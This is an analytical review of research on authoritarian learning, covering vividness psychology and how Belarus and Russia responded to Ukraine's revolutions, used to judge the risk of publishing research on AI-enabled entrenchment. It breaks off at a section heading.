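# Do autocrats learn from the fall of other rulers or from scholarship, and what does that mean for publishing research on AI-enabled entrenchment?

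## What rulers can learn from, and why it matters for publishing research

Authoritarian learning is a change in a regime's beliefs, skills or procedures for keeping power, drawn from its own successes and failures or those of others. Political scientists became interested in it after the colour revolutions, the protest movements that removed governments in Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004) and Kyrgyzstan (2005) after disputed elections. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which brought down the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, gave them many more cases to study. Most of this research is about why authoritarian regimes last as long as they do. It also matters to people who study artificial intelligence (AI), because it bears on whether an ambitious ruler would learn anything from their papers.

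AI-enabled entrenchment is the use of AI to seize power or to make existing rule much harder to remove. A paper that explains how a small group could do this, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* does, could help legislators and AI companies prevent it, but it could also help somebody who wants to try it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people thinking of working on the problem, lists "giving power-seeking actors ideas" among the ways such work could backfire. Discussing a danger could also draw a harmful actor's attention to an option that was already available, a risk called attention hazard. 80,000 Hours considers detailed threat-modelling easier to misuse than work on mitigations, such as transparency measures and audits of AI systems, so a researcher might publish the mitigations and withhold some of the threat-modelling.

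There is a reassuring answer to all this, which goes as follows:

1. Rulers learn how to keep power chiefly from peer events, meaning dramatic things that happen to other rulers, such as an ouster, a killing or a revolution.
2. Published analysis (scholarship, think-tank reports and similar work that anyone can read) therefore moves them little.
3. Publishing research on AI-enabled entrenchment therefore adds little risk.

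Older work on how states learn gives some support to the premise about peer events. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, proposed that states tend to learn only from high-impact events, such as large wars and economic depressions, and that they draw simple lessons about which policies succeed and which fail. Reiter tested the idea on small powers' choices of alliances in the twentieth century, which are quite different from a dictator's decisions about how to handle a crowd. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, points to the "lessons of Munich", the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. American presidents invoked these lessons over Korea, Cuba, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, as did the British prime minister Anthony Eden over Suez. Levy judges that inferences from experience often affect policy far more than the normal rules of evidence would warrant.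 These were elected leaders making foreign policy, though, and autocrats may differ. Psychologists have proposed a general mechanism, which is that vivid information influences people more than dry information does.

Publishing research could do harm even if rulers learn mostly from events and are rarely influenced by scholarship. Analysis could supply something a ruler hadn't learned from events, such as a workable method. And a ruler might do enormous harm the one time scholarship does have an influence.

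Psychological experiments can show whether people in general give more weight to concrete, emotional information, but a security council with a research staff may not behave like an experimental subject. Testing whether rulers learn mainly from what happens to their peers requires tracing what particular regimes did after particular events. Testing whether published analysis has little influence on rulers requires different cases, in which scholars did get a hearing, because a study of revolutions alone will mostly find lessons from revolutions. The risk of publishing is even harder to assess, because it depends on how much a publication adds to what the same actor would have learned without it, and nobody can observe what that would have been.

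### What counts as authoritarian learning

Scholars disagree about how much the term should cover. In 2017 Stephen Hall and Thomas Ambrosio restricted it to cases where an autocracy adopts methods of survival because of what has worked or failed for "other governments", meaning foreign ones.

Hall (2023), in the *Introduction* to *The Authoritarian International*, a book on Belarus, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine, extended that definition to include learning from a regime's own past. For example, during protests in Belarus in 2006, the authorities let demonstrators put up a tent city in central Minsk, where 10,000 people gathered. Clearing it took extensive force and brought more Western sanctions. When protests came again in 2010, security forces kept people from gathering in the centre and made arrests quickly. Hall treats this change as a direct lesson from 2006, though it would not count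 as learning under the 2017 definition. Hall also adapts Levy's account of learning as a change of "beliefs, skills, or procedures", but concedes that changes of belief are hard to investigate and in practice looks for new tactics, laws and institutions.

Under the broadest definition in the field, autocratic actors learn when they assess how appropriate and effective ideas, rules, norms and practices are, based on their observed usefulness. Nothing has to change as a result. This learning happens inside democracies as well as dictatorships.

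| Case | Hall and Ambrosio (2017) | Hall (2023) | Most expansive definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A security service studies a revolution abroad and changes its police tactics | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A regime stops protest camps because its own last one got out of hand | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| A ruler concludes from a neighbour's fall that a new policy is necessary but cannot carry it out | Does not count | Counts, though the change of belief is hard to show | Counts |
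| Officials examine a foreign technique, reject it and go on believing what they believed before | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

Some rulers learn something but cannot act on it. In *Authoritarian Regime Learning*, Bank and Edel (2015) compared Algeria, Bahrain, Jordan and Syria early in the Arab uprisings and treated learning as separate from policy change. They use Bahrain to argue that internal power structures, foreign pressure and limited state capacity can stop a regime from applying a lesson. For the publishing decision, this favours Hall's 2023 definition over the narrow one, because a ruler who takes an idea from a paper and waits years for the technology has learned something even though no policy has changed.

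All three definitions tie learning to what somebody has already tried. A ruler who picked up an untried method from a technical paper would not fit comfortably under any of them. Scholars of authoritarian learning have mostly looked for rulers copying what others have done, so their silence about borrowing from theory is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

### Four sources of lessons

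Rulers can learn from their own past and from earlier governments in their country, a source outsiders tend to overlook. Those lessons can be bad ones. Belarus took its "social parasite" law from Soviet legislation, but taxed unemployed people instead of sending them into internal exile as the Soviet authorities had. According to Hall, the tax set off the first state-wide protests under the president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka.

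The reassuring argument rests on peer events. Lukashenka and the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević visited each other regularly until Milošević fell in 2000, when protesters in Belgrade shouted "Today Milošević, tomorrow Lukashenka". It is hard to imagine a journal article having the same effect. But peer events are mostly failures, and regimes also learn from success. Hall notes that researchers have studied failure more, partly because it is easier to see.

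Officials from different regimes also learn from each other directly. In 2012 Nikolai Patrushev, who headed Russia's Security Council, flew to Algiers to meet his Algerian counterpart. Hall's 2023 article *The Authoritarian International*, a short companion to the book, describes the trip as a fact-finding mission on how Algeria had contained its protests, though the official account referred vaguely to prospects for the region. One of Hall's interviewees joked that 90 per cent of what to do can be found on Google. Hall accepts the point but thinks direct exchange matters more, arguing that good survival strategies take "more than browsing Google". Regional organisations give officials places to meet. Some post-Soviet ones also collect their members' laws and run joint exercises, nominally against terrorism, in which security forces practise dealing with protesters.

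Regimes also talk with outsiders they hire. In *Transnational Diffusion and Cooperation in the Middle East* (2016), a collection from the Project on Middle East Political Science (POMEPS), Reinoud Leenders describes Western security companies in Dubai that offer to embed staff in clients' agencies. Former American military personnel make up almost all the staff of Abu Dhabi's National Defense College. Leenders suspects that regimes learn a good deal about control at home from such ties, but he leaves this for further research.

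Internal and published analysis have very different readers. Internal analysis is done by a regime's own staff, security services, party schools or academies. In 2005, for example, the KDB, the Belarusian security service, compiled a dossier on the colour revolutions and on protests at home, concentrating on Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004. Published analysis has no comparable place in Hall's account. Hall identifies ten sites of learning, including security services, interior ministries, embassies and parliaments, but no universities or think tanks. This supports the reassuring argument only loosely, because Hall was mapping networks of elites and state bodies, and admits that most learning probably takes place where no information about it exists. Officials at any of the ten sites could also be reading published scholarship.

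Bank and Edel found that regimes learn mainly from others that are geographically close and politically similar. Their finding is about which regimes other regimes watch, so a regime could still learn even from a foreign academic who writes about its neighbor.

### Why "events or scholarship" is too simple a choice

The KDB dossier shows that Belarus learned from both an event and analysis. The service would have had little reason to write the dossier without the Orange Revolution, which also provided much of the raw material. The analysts worked out what to do, and without their dossier the revolution would mainly have frightened the regime.

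Rulers also have to interpret the events they learn from. Viktor Yanukovych failed to become president of Ukraine in 2004 and won the office in 2010. In Hall's reconstruction, Yanukovych thought that the outgoing president in 2004, Leonid Kuchma, had made the mistake of tolerating too many rival clans and failing to dominate state institutions. Yanukovych therefore tightened control over institutions and cut other clans off from resources. The excluded elites helped to depose him after the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 had begun. A competent analyst might have offered a different reading of 2004, that a president survives by keeping powerful factions content. Published work could therefore matter even to a ruler who cares only about events, because the ruler can use it to interpret them.

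Lynch (2016) observes in *How Arab Authoritarian Regimes Learned to Defeat Popular Protests* that Arab regimes already knew how to watch dissidents but still had to learn specific methods for infiltrating and exploiting social media. The fall of a neighbour could show them that online organising was dangerous, but not how to infiltrate it.

Rulers also draw on open sources other than scholarship. One of Hall's interviewees traced Russia's 2012 law on "foreign agents", which burdens organisations that receive foreign support, to the American Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Russia made more restrictive. The American statute is public but was not written as advice for autocrats.

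### What counts as evidence

Two regimes can adopt the same policy in quick succession without one having learned from the other. Hall complains that much of the literature infers learning from such cases. Lynch gives the simplest objection, that no government had to be taught to jail opponents, censor the press or clear protesters from a square. Thomas Richter and André Bank, in the POMEPS collection, call the alternative explanation "similar responses to similar conditions".

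Even persuasive examples of learning from another government's fall can turn out to be weaker than they look. The Tunisian Islamist party Ennahda decided to give up power in the summer of 2013, soon after Egypt's army had overthrown a government led by the Muslim Brotherhood. Monica Marks, whose research Lynch summarises, found that Tunisian politics and arguments inside the party influenced the decision more than the coup did, although many observers had attributed it to the coup.

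Four kinds of trace count for more than resemblance: documents, stated reasons, timing and specific copying.

Documents from inside a regime are the best evidence and the rarest. Investigators obtained Syrian papers from 2011 in which a central crisis committee told local security forces in Deir al-Zour to use more torture and to detain people for lesser acts. Steven Heydemann, a political scientist at Smith College, uses them in the POMEPS collection to show how quickly new practices can spread down a security service. The papers show that procedures changed and who ordered the change. To show that the regime learned from abroad, a document would also have to connect the order to a foreign example.

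An official's stated reasons are useful evidence of learning when they are given in private or against the official's own interest. One of Hall's interviewees recalled that when advisers brought up European practices, Yanukovych would often answer, "That's great, but what about Russia." This is good evidence of where he looked for models, though it rests on one anonymous person's memory. Public statements are less reliable, because a ruler who blames a foreign revolution for a new law may have wanted the law anyway.

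Timing can rule out a source more firmly than it can confirm one. Hall reports that Belarus tightened its law on internet access a week after the head of its presidential administration met Chinese Communist Party officials in China. A week is very little time to draft a law, so the text may have been ready before the trip.

Identical wording is stronger evidence of copying, because parliaments do not arrive at the same sentences by chance. Researchers whom Hall cites found the same wording in legislation on assembly, civil society and political participation in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Hall thinks the likely channel was an inter-parliamentary assembly that harmonises the laws of post-Soviet states. If so, the match shows where the text came from but little about what any of the five rulers believed.

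Claims that rulers learn from scholarship have to meet the same standard. A translated book in a president's library is about as weak a sign of influence as a similarity between two policies. An internal memo that names the book, or an official programme that reproduces its unusual recommendation, would be much stronger evidence. Even if scholarship influences rulers as much as the experiences of other rulers do, it will leave fewer such traces, because a revolution next door is public knowledge, while reading is private and a ruler has little reason to credit a foreign professor.

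## Do vivid events outweigh analysis? The psychological evidence

The belief that rulers learn mostly from events depends on a chain of psychological effects. A ruler hears that a neighbouring ruler has fallen and pays close attention because the news is dramatic. Footage of the crowds makes the case easy to remember. A year later, when the police ask whether to let a demonstration go ahead, the neighbour's fall comes to mind before the many demonstrations that came to nothing. Because the fall is easy to recall, the ruler assumes that such falls are common, and because the two countries are alike, he assumes that the same could happen at home. A staff paper on how often protests bring down governments would be a better guide, but it is duller and easier to forget.

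The last steps of the chain involve two mental shortcuts. People use the availability heuristic when they judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They use the representativeness heuristic when they judge a case by its resemblance to a known example and give too little weight to the differences.

Suppose that 40 autocrats face large protests over a decade and 4 of them fall, a rate of 10 per cent. A ruler remembers all 4 falls, which were on television for weeks, but only 6 of the 36 survivals. Judging by the cases that come to mind, which is the availability heuristic, the ruler puts the danger at 40 per cent. Now suppose that the ruler is an ageing president grooming a son for the job, as was the latest autocrat to fall. Under the representativeness heuristic, this resemblance makes the same fate look almost certain. But if 10 of the 40 autocrats fitted that description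 and 2 of those 10 fell, the resemblance justifies an estimate of only 20 per cent.

Either shortcut makes the ruler more frightened than the numbers warrant. But both affect only how likely or relevant a danger seems, so they don't determine where the ruler looks for a response.

### Laboratory tests of vividness

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross proposed that vivid information influences people more than pallid, abstract information does. They defined vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete enough to evoke mental images, and close to the person in time, space or sensory experience. The overthrow of a neighbouring ruler fits that definition. Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000), list Nisbett and Ross's reasons, which include closer attention, more mental rehearsal and easier recall.

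Early experiments gave the proposal little support. Taylor and Thompson reviewed them in 1982 and judged the effect to be "weak if existent at all". In 1988 Collins, Taylor and two colleagues called it illusory. In their two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. People seem to overrate the persuasive power of vivid material, so they may be wrong to find it obvious that a dictator learns more from a televised killing than from a journal article.

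Taylor and Thompson suspected that laboratory conditions masked the effect of vividness, because experimenters usually give people one message and ask them to concentrate on it, whereas in ordinary life a vivid message has to compete for attention. Frey and Eagly tested this in 1993 by letting some participants attend to whatever they liked. Under those conditions, the vivid message was less persuasive, and the result held in a second experiment.

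Smith and Shaffer thought that the images in Frey and Eagly's messages had distracted people from the argument. One message argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, but its vivid version described the terrorists as "foaming martyrs", which might well make a passenger want to hear about the threat. In Smith and Shaffer's own experiment, 45 students read health warnings. Those whose version had images that fitted the argument ("bloody, bone-crushing accidents") recalled about 6.5 points on average. Those who read a plain version, or one with irrelevant images such as reactions slowed to a snail's pace, recalled about 4.2.

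*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) provides the best overall estimate, combining 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. It measures effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Experiments in the calculation | Effect on attitudes | Effect on intentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |
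| Without small samples | 0.22 | 0.32 |

So the effect exists but is modest. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.31 means the average person who saw the vivid message was more favourable than about 62 per cent of those who saw the dull one. At 0.17 the figure is about 57 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50 per cent.

Even the lower figures may be somewhat high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the underlying numbers, which probably removed some null findings. They concluded that publication bias was unlikely because their test for it fell just short of significance, but with so few experiments, that result is weak evidence.

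Results also varied widely between experiments. Vividness had more effect where participants remembered more of the message, as the availability explanation predicts, though this comparison used only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions. Vividness also changed attitudes more on positive topics than on negative ones, and the fall of a peer is a very negative topic for a ruler. Blondé and Girandola found no support for Smith and Shaffer's idea that the images have to fit the argument.

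These experiments were very different from the situations in which autocrats make decisions. About four in five used students, and most of the messages were health warnings or advertisements. Many compared a photograph with a diagram or concrete words with abstract ones, which is not much like comparing a revolution with a research paper. Three compared stories directly with statistics, and their effects were −0.08, 0.12 and 2.22.

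### Stories against statistics

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined the results of 61 papers on whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more. They found that it depends on how emotionally involved people are. Anecdotes have more influence when a threat is severe, the issue is health or the person is directly affected, while statistics have more influence when the threat is mild or falls on somebody else.

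The findings of Freling and colleagues suggest that a ruler with crowds outside the palace, facing a severe and personal threat, would give more weight to a neighbour's fate than to a table of survival rates. Statistics are more likely to outweigh examples when the same ruler is choosing between surveillance systems in a quiet year. The same applies to many of the officials who prepare the options, since they can often keep their jobs under the next government. Someone who hopes to seize power may also have years to read. Peer events could therefore dominate during a crisis, while analysis matters more in the long periods between crises, when regimes do much of their planning.

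Memory gives events a further advantage. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports experiments in which a statistic's effect on people's beliefs faded by 73 per cent within a day and a story's by 32 per cent. In the main experiment, described in the researchers' column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, 984 people guessed whether a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. Each person judged three products, after seeing a statistic summarising many reviews for one, a story giving a single review in detail for another and nothing for the third. Immediately afterwards, the statistics had moved their guesses by about 20 percentage points and the stories by about 18. A day later, the figures were about 5 and 12.

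This advantage has limits that matter for rulers. It disappeared when participants had heard many similar stories, which competed with each other in memory. A ruler who has watched five governments fall may therefore remember each less distinctly than one who has watched a single government fall. Statistics also became easier to recall when the experimenters added context, as scholars routinely do by building papers around cases and scenarios. Regimes can also rely on written records instead of memory. Belarus's security service, for example, had a dossier on the Orange Revolution.

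Stories can influence people even when they know the stories are irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to judge hypothetical companies after seeing an analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short story attached. Each person judged four companies, then learned that the verdicts for two of them were about a different company and therefore irrelevant. An irrelevant verdict on its own still moved their beliefs by about 1 percentage point, and one with a story moved them by 4.2. About a third of the extra effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them. By analogy, a ruler whose advisers explain that Tunisia is nothing like home might still come away a little more worried. But the extra 3 percentage points is a small effect, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced the stories with neutral ones.

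### Protesters and opposition leaders

Political scientist Kurt Weyland's *Making Waves* (2014) applies the two heuristics to revolutions. Louis Philippe of France fell on 24 February 1848. Protests began in Baden on 27 February and had reached Stuttgart, Munich, Vienna, Berlin and Copenhagen by 21 March. Weyland argues that people elsewhere saw the French overthrow their king and rashly concluded from that one success that they could do the same at home. Most were wrong, because rulers in central and eastern Europe still controlled their armies and used them to take back the concessions they had made.

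Later waves were slower and more successful. Weyland attributes this to the growth of mass parties and trade unions, whose leaders had better information and more political experience than a crowd. After the Russian revolutions of 1917, German and Austrian party leaders tried to calm unrest among their supporters and pushed for democracy only once military defeat gave them an opening. In Latin America in the 1970s and 1980s, the main foreign model for opposition leaders was Spain's negotiated transition from dictatorship.

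The Spanish example counts against the view that people learn only from dramatic events. Weyland describes negotiated transitions as sober and unexciting, and says they did not prompt ordinary people to rush to imitate them. But organised leaders still learned from Spain. If opposition politicians could learn from a dull success abroad, a capable interior ministry presumably could too.

In *The Arab Spring* (2012), Weyland likens the uprisings of 2011 to those of 1848 and argues that people in many countries drew rash inferences from the fall of Tunisia's dictator. The spread of protest across 20 countries in the Middle East and North Africa between December 2010 and April 2011 broadly fits this account. The odds that a protest would be followed by one in another country within a week were about ten times as high if it had removed a ruler. The ratio was about seven over two weeks, four over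 three weeks and two after that. Protesters were no more likely to follow a neighbouring country or one with a similar political system, although careful reasoners should have considered both.

Only Tunisia and Egypt count as successes in that comparison, so the result depends heavily on two cases. The order in which protests broke out also cannot show what protesters were thinking. Someone might join quickly because a large crowd is safer than a small one, without overestimating the chances of victory.

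*The Surprising Rationality behind the Diffusion of Mass Uprisings* (Bochsler, Freyburg and Ruth-Lovell) argues against Weyland that a foreign uprising is real evidence that other autocracies nearby are vulnerable. If so, a wave of protest should coincide with more regime breakdowns, more concessions or more repression, and the paper proposes to look for these in data on authoritarian countries. It is hard to distinguish this theory from Weyland's by the speed of imitation alone. They differ most clearly on whether the imitators had good reason to expect success. The failures of 1848 and 2011 favour Weyland on that point, but they do not prove that people reasoned badly, because a sensible gamble can still fail.

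This dispute matters for the publishing decision because only Weyland's side gives much support to the reassuring claim that scholarship has little influence. People who follow events because events are informative should follow good analysis for the same reason. The claim therefore requires a bias strong enough to make rulers neglect useful information when it is dull. But the evidence for such a bias in 1848 and 2011 is mostly about protesters, who had far less information than the governments they were trying to remove.

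### Generals, elites and rulers

Weyland's *Revolution and Reaction* (2019) offers evidence that bears more directly on rulers. It covers Latin America after Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959. Left-wing radicals across the region tried to repeat Castro's success. Conservatives and many centrists likewise concluded that their own governments could fall as easily as Cuba's had. Weyland thinks a communist takeover was quite unlikely in most places. Even so, armed forces repeatedly set up dictatorships, and Weyland lists 16 of them in seven South American countries between 1962 and 1980.

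Misjudging the danger explains only part of this. Weyland adds loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Revolution threatened property, rank and perhaps life, so its opponents fought harder than its supporters, and many citizens accepted a dictatorship as the lesser evil. Weyland also uses loss aversion to explain why the new regimes killed and tortured far more people than staying in power required.

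This may not have been an overreaction. Communists may have failed to take power partly because armies crushed them, and if so, the low number of successful revolutions is a poor measure of the original danger. Weyland can point to repression that continued long after guerrillas had stopped being a threat, but this is better evidence that the brutality was excessive than that the first decision to act was. The study also mostly covers officers, politicians and business elites rather than sitting autocrats, and their countries often still had elected governments.

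The Cuban case is still the best evidence that a single dramatic event can frighten powerful people into drastic action, but it is much weaker evidence about where they get their methods. *Diffusion Effects of the Cuban Revolution* (Weyland, 2019) describes governments responding with pre-emptive reform as well as repression. Because the same revolution led to opposite policies, something else must have helped governments choose between them.

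Research on foreign policy examines individual leaders more directly. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that statesmen learn most from events they lived through, especially early in their careers, and from events with large consequences for their own country. They tend to pay more attention to what happened than to why, so they apply the lesson too widely. Scholars have since found signs of the availability heuristic in American, Soviet, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani foreign policy. The Soviet and Chinese cases are useful because those leaders were autocrats, although their decisions were about other states rather than crowds at home.

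Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) looks at how American officials decided to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. Officials might have cited Munich or Korea in public only to sell the policy, so Khong used documents and interviews to find out which analogies they used among themselves. The Korean War was especially influential. Officials took from it that American troops could save South Vietnam, but that going too far might bring China into the war, which helps to explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual escalation over something harsher. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the escalation, pointed instead to the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but he lost the argument.

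Khong's account shows that rulers can learn a method from an event as well as be frightened by it, which supports the reassuring argument. A ruler who remembers how a neighbour cleared a square has a rough plan. But that plan is limited to what somebody has already tried, and it may work badly in a different country. The officials of 1965 had plenty of expert analysis and still relied on the analogy with the Korean War. This suggests that policymakers give analysis less weight than a memorable precedent when the two conflict, but it is weak evidence about cases where no precedent exists.

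Showing that availability influenced a leader requires unusually good records. A researcher needs to know what the leader believed before the event, what lesson they drew from it, and whether that lesson changed a decision. It also helps to know whether colleagues who lived through the same event drew the same lesson. Democracies eventually open many of their archives, but few autocracies do, so much less evidence of this quality exists about rulers trying to survive at home.

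### Who is most prone to these errors

Weyland thinks some people are more prone to rash inference than others. *A Theory of Reactionary Waves* (2019) argues that broad parties with real internal debate reasoned better about the Cuban Revolution than unorganised groups did. Tight-knit organisations that demanded uniformity made the distortions worse, presumably because no member could safely say that the leader was exaggerating.

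By this reasoning, a dictator surrounded by flatterers should be the most likely to overlearn from a neighbour's fall, and a regime whose officials can argue with each other should be the least likely. Some autocracies are of the second kind. In 1848 the defenders of the old order at first believed, like the crowds, that a revolution like the one in Paris could happen anywhere. They soon recovered because they had long experience of government and were used to debating policy among themselves, which let them assess their actual position and restore autocratic control step by step.

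The reassuring argument may therefore be weakest for the regimes that reason best. They are less likely to panic over events in a similar regime and more likely to have staff who read, compare cases and notice a useful method in a paper. The Chinese Communist Party is hard to place on this scale because it studies other regimes' failures at great length but also punishes members who stray too far from the official line.

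## Tracing lessons from Ukraine's revolutions in Belarus and Russia

The governments of Belarus and Russia both saw a friendly or familiar government fall in neighbouring Ukraine, and both then changed how they dealt with protest. Most of the detailed research on whether they learned from Ukraine is by Stephen Hall. *Measuring Authoritarian Tendencies in Belarus, Moldova, Russia, and Ukraine* (Hall, 2023) describes a comparison of the four countries based on interviews and process-tracing (following a suspected cause step by step and checking the evidence for each step), supplemented by secondary literature and news reports. *Learning from External Failure* (Hall, 2023) concludes that the Orange Revolution directly contributed to "preventive counter-revolutions" in Belarus and Russia and that both also learned from the Euromaidan. The evidence for Moldova was much thinner.

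Hall's standard of proof has risen. In *Can authoritarian regimes learn?*, Hall (2014) inferred learning from similarities between the institutions of four post-Soviet regimes, which seemed unlikely to have arisen separately. In the later book, Hall looks instead for contacts between officials. A reviewer for H-Soz-Kult, an online forum for historians, praised the research into these networks but doubted that it proved learning, since officials can meet without learning from each other. The reviewer also complained that the anonymous interviews have no place or date, that "it is likely that" often introduces claims with only anecdotal support, and that the book does not examine in depth how the lessons affected government policy. Hall's claims are therefore most convincing where a document, a date or an official's own words support them.

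### Belarus

Hall thinks Belarus began preparing for a revolution in Minsk after Milošević fell in 2000. Over the next decade, the authorities infiltrated the opposition, used the media to rally support for Lukashenka and ran candidates they controlled so that elections would look competitive. Lukashenka had reason to worry about what had happened in Serbia, but he was also winning elections by fraud and facing protests about it, so he would have wanted most of these tactics even if Milošević had stayed in power.

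The link to the Orange Revolution is better documented. Human Rights Watch reported that the Belarusian authorities spent 2005 trying to pre-empt a similar uprising at the presidential election of March 2006. According to the Belarusian human rights group Viasna (2005), the head of the KDB, Stsiapan Sukharenka, told Reuters in November 2005 that the United States wanted a change of government modelled on the colour revolutions and was using non-state organisations to prepare groups for it. Sukharenka had an interest in exaggerating foreign plots, so his statement is weak evidence of what the KDB believed.

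The KDB's 2005 dossier is much stronger evidence, because it was an internal study. Hall draws his account of it from earlier research by the political scientist Elena Korosteleva, and adds that Belarusian embassy staff in Kyiv gathered the information. That addition is an inference from three interviewees, who argued that people from most embassies would have gone to see the protests and that Belarusians must have been among them. Hall's *Introduction* also credits the dossier with helping the regime devise anti-protest tactics, but does not link it to any particular tactic.

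Lukashenka also had domestic reasons to tighten control. In October 2004, a month before the crowds gathered in Kyiv, he held a flawed referendum that allowed him to run for a third term, and both the government and the opposition then began preparing for the 2006 presidential election. Prosecutions of opposition activists were already under way and continued. The Orange Revolution probably explains why the KDB was so concerned with foreign-funded training, but it explains much less of the repression as a whole.

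The events of March 2006 make it harder to believe that studying the Orange Revolution had changed how the Belarusian authorities handled crowds. The revolution's best-known feature was a tent camp in the middle of Kyiv, yet the authorities let protesters put one up in Minsk even though the dossier had already been written. The protest was also not the foreign-made coup that Sukharenka had predicted. Korosteleva (2009), in *Was There a Quiet Revolution?*, argues that the opposition did not knowingly orchestrate it and that nobody designed it to overthrow the regime. Police arrested between 500 and 1,000 people over five days, and courts sentenced 392 of them.

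Two of Hall's interviewees described the quick crackdown of December 2010 as a lesson from 2006, so it came from events in Minsk and only indirectly, if at all, from Kyiv. The crackdown may also have been quick partly because some people in the crowd smashed doors and windows at the main government building on election night. Still, the sequence suggests that the KDB studied protest because of the Orange Revolution, but the regime changed its policing because of its own failure.

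The Euromaidan was harder to interpret because Ukraine went through both a revolution and a Russian attack within a few months. Officials who agreed that it was a warning could still disagree about what to guard against. Lithuania Tribune's *Minsk Fears Moscow-inspired ‘colour revolution’ in Belarus* describes this difficulty behind Belarus's next military doctrine. The government now worried that Moscow, too, might inspire a colour revolution, and measures against one threat could make another more likely.

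### Russia after the Orange Revolution

Even without the Orange Revolution, the Kremlin would have had reasons to tighten control in 2005. *Obszar WNP* (2020), from a University of Warsaw yearbook, covers Russia in that year and finds that the Kremlin drew conclusions from Ukraine and tightened its control over public activism. But it also describes mass protests in Russia after the government replaced benefits in kind with cash payments. The yearbook's chapter on 2004, also called *Obszar WNP*, describes a government that was already centralising power, using a series of terrorist attacks as a pretext.

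The clearest candidate for a lesson the Kremlin took from Kyiv is Nashi ("Ours"), a pro-government youth movement founded in spring 2005. Young activists had helped to fill the centre of Kyiv a few months earlier, and Nashi gave the Kremlin a young crowd of its own. But Nashi's leader, Vasily Yakemenko, had already been running a pro-Putin youth group called Walking Together since 2000. The Orange Revolution is therefore a better explanation for why the Kremlin wanted a bigger and more political movement than for where it got the idea of a pro-government youth group.

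Hall argues that much of the Kremlin's early effort against colour revolutions came from direct dialogue with Belarus, although Moscow is commonly thought to instruct its smaller neighbours. He calls Belarus a testing ground and cites the political scientist Vladimir Gel'man, who found that the Kremlin responded to protests in 2011–12 by copying methods Belarus had used in 2010.

In May 2005, the two security services made closely matching public claims. RFE/RL's *Belarus* reports that Nikolai Patrushev, then head of Russia's Federal Security Service, told the Russian parliament that the International Republican Institute had set aside $5 million to finance opposition movements in Belarus. He said the institute, an American organisation that trains political parties abroad, was also considering using leaders of the Orange Revolution as trainers. The KDB's deputy chairman said on television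 the same day that his service had further evidence. The next day, Sukharenka claimed that the West had already provided $5 million for a coup. The institute said it spent about $500,000 a year on Belarus.

The matching figure shows that the claims had a common source, but the two services need not have coordinated privately, because Sukharenka could have got the figure from Patrushev's speech. The episode is more useful for showing that both services attributed the Orange Revolution to foreign money and training. Officials who accept that explanation will want to cut off the money.

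Russia's foreign agents law is a doubtful case of learning from Ukraine. Parliament passed it in July 2012, more than seven years after the Orange Revolution and over a year before the Euromaidan began, but soon after the Moscow protests of 2011–12. The Kremlin may have learned from Ukraine to suspect foreign-funded groups, but the protests at home better explain why it acted in 2012. If Hall's interviewee is right, the model for the law was American.

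Later laws in other countries are more informative about how regimes learn. Azerbaijan passed restrictive legislation on non-governmental organisations in 2013, Tajikistan in 2014, Kazakhstan in 2016, and Ukraine and China in 2017. Hall thinks the Russian law probably influenced them, and suggests that post-Soviet governments often copy Russian legislation by looking at it, without direct transfer from Moscow. If so, governments needed only the public text to copy the law.

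### Russia after the Euromaidan

When Yanukovych fell in February 2014, the political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya expected the Kremlin to study the causes "under a microscope" and then try to stop the revolution from spreading. According to Eurasia Review, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told a Moscow security conference that year that he saw Western involvement in 25 colour revolutions, from Eastern Europe to Africa. The length of his list suggests that the military was fitting events to a theory it already held.

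Eurasia Review traces the theory back to the revolution in Yugoslavia and quotes Putin as saying "we remember 1999 very well". But Milošević fell in 2000, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, so Putin may have been remembering the air strikes rather than the revolution. The theory has lasted, and Pozirk's *Russian intelligence accuses West of preparing for “color revolution” in Belarus* (2026) reports a warning about a revolution supposedly planned for 2030.

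Two later measures are often linked to the Euromaidan. The first was the anti-Maidan, a merger of pro-Kremlin groups that Hall considers a lesson drawn directly from Kyiv. The name makes the connection hard to deny, but it was an odd model to copy because Yanukovych's supporters had held rallies under the same name and had not kept him in power. The Euromaidan probably explains the timing of the merger, but the Kremlin had already been putting loyal crowds on the street since Nashi, about ten years earlier.

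The National Guard may matter more, but the evidence that it was a lesson from Ukraine is weaker. Putin created it in 2016 from the Interior Ministry's troops and riot police, and its commander answers directly to the president. Yanukovych had fled Kyiv at about the time the police abandoned the city centre, so another ruler might well have concluded that he needed armed units of his own. But this only gives Putin a possible motive, and he may have had others. He waited two years, a parliamentary election was due that September, and taking troops from the Interior Ministry also weakened a potential rival. There were also protests at home. Hall records that in 2016 security forces practised against protesters outside Lyubertsy, near Moscow, while real protests were going on in the capital. Showing that Putin created the guard because of Kyiv would require a planning document or a witness to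 the decision.

### What officials learn from each other

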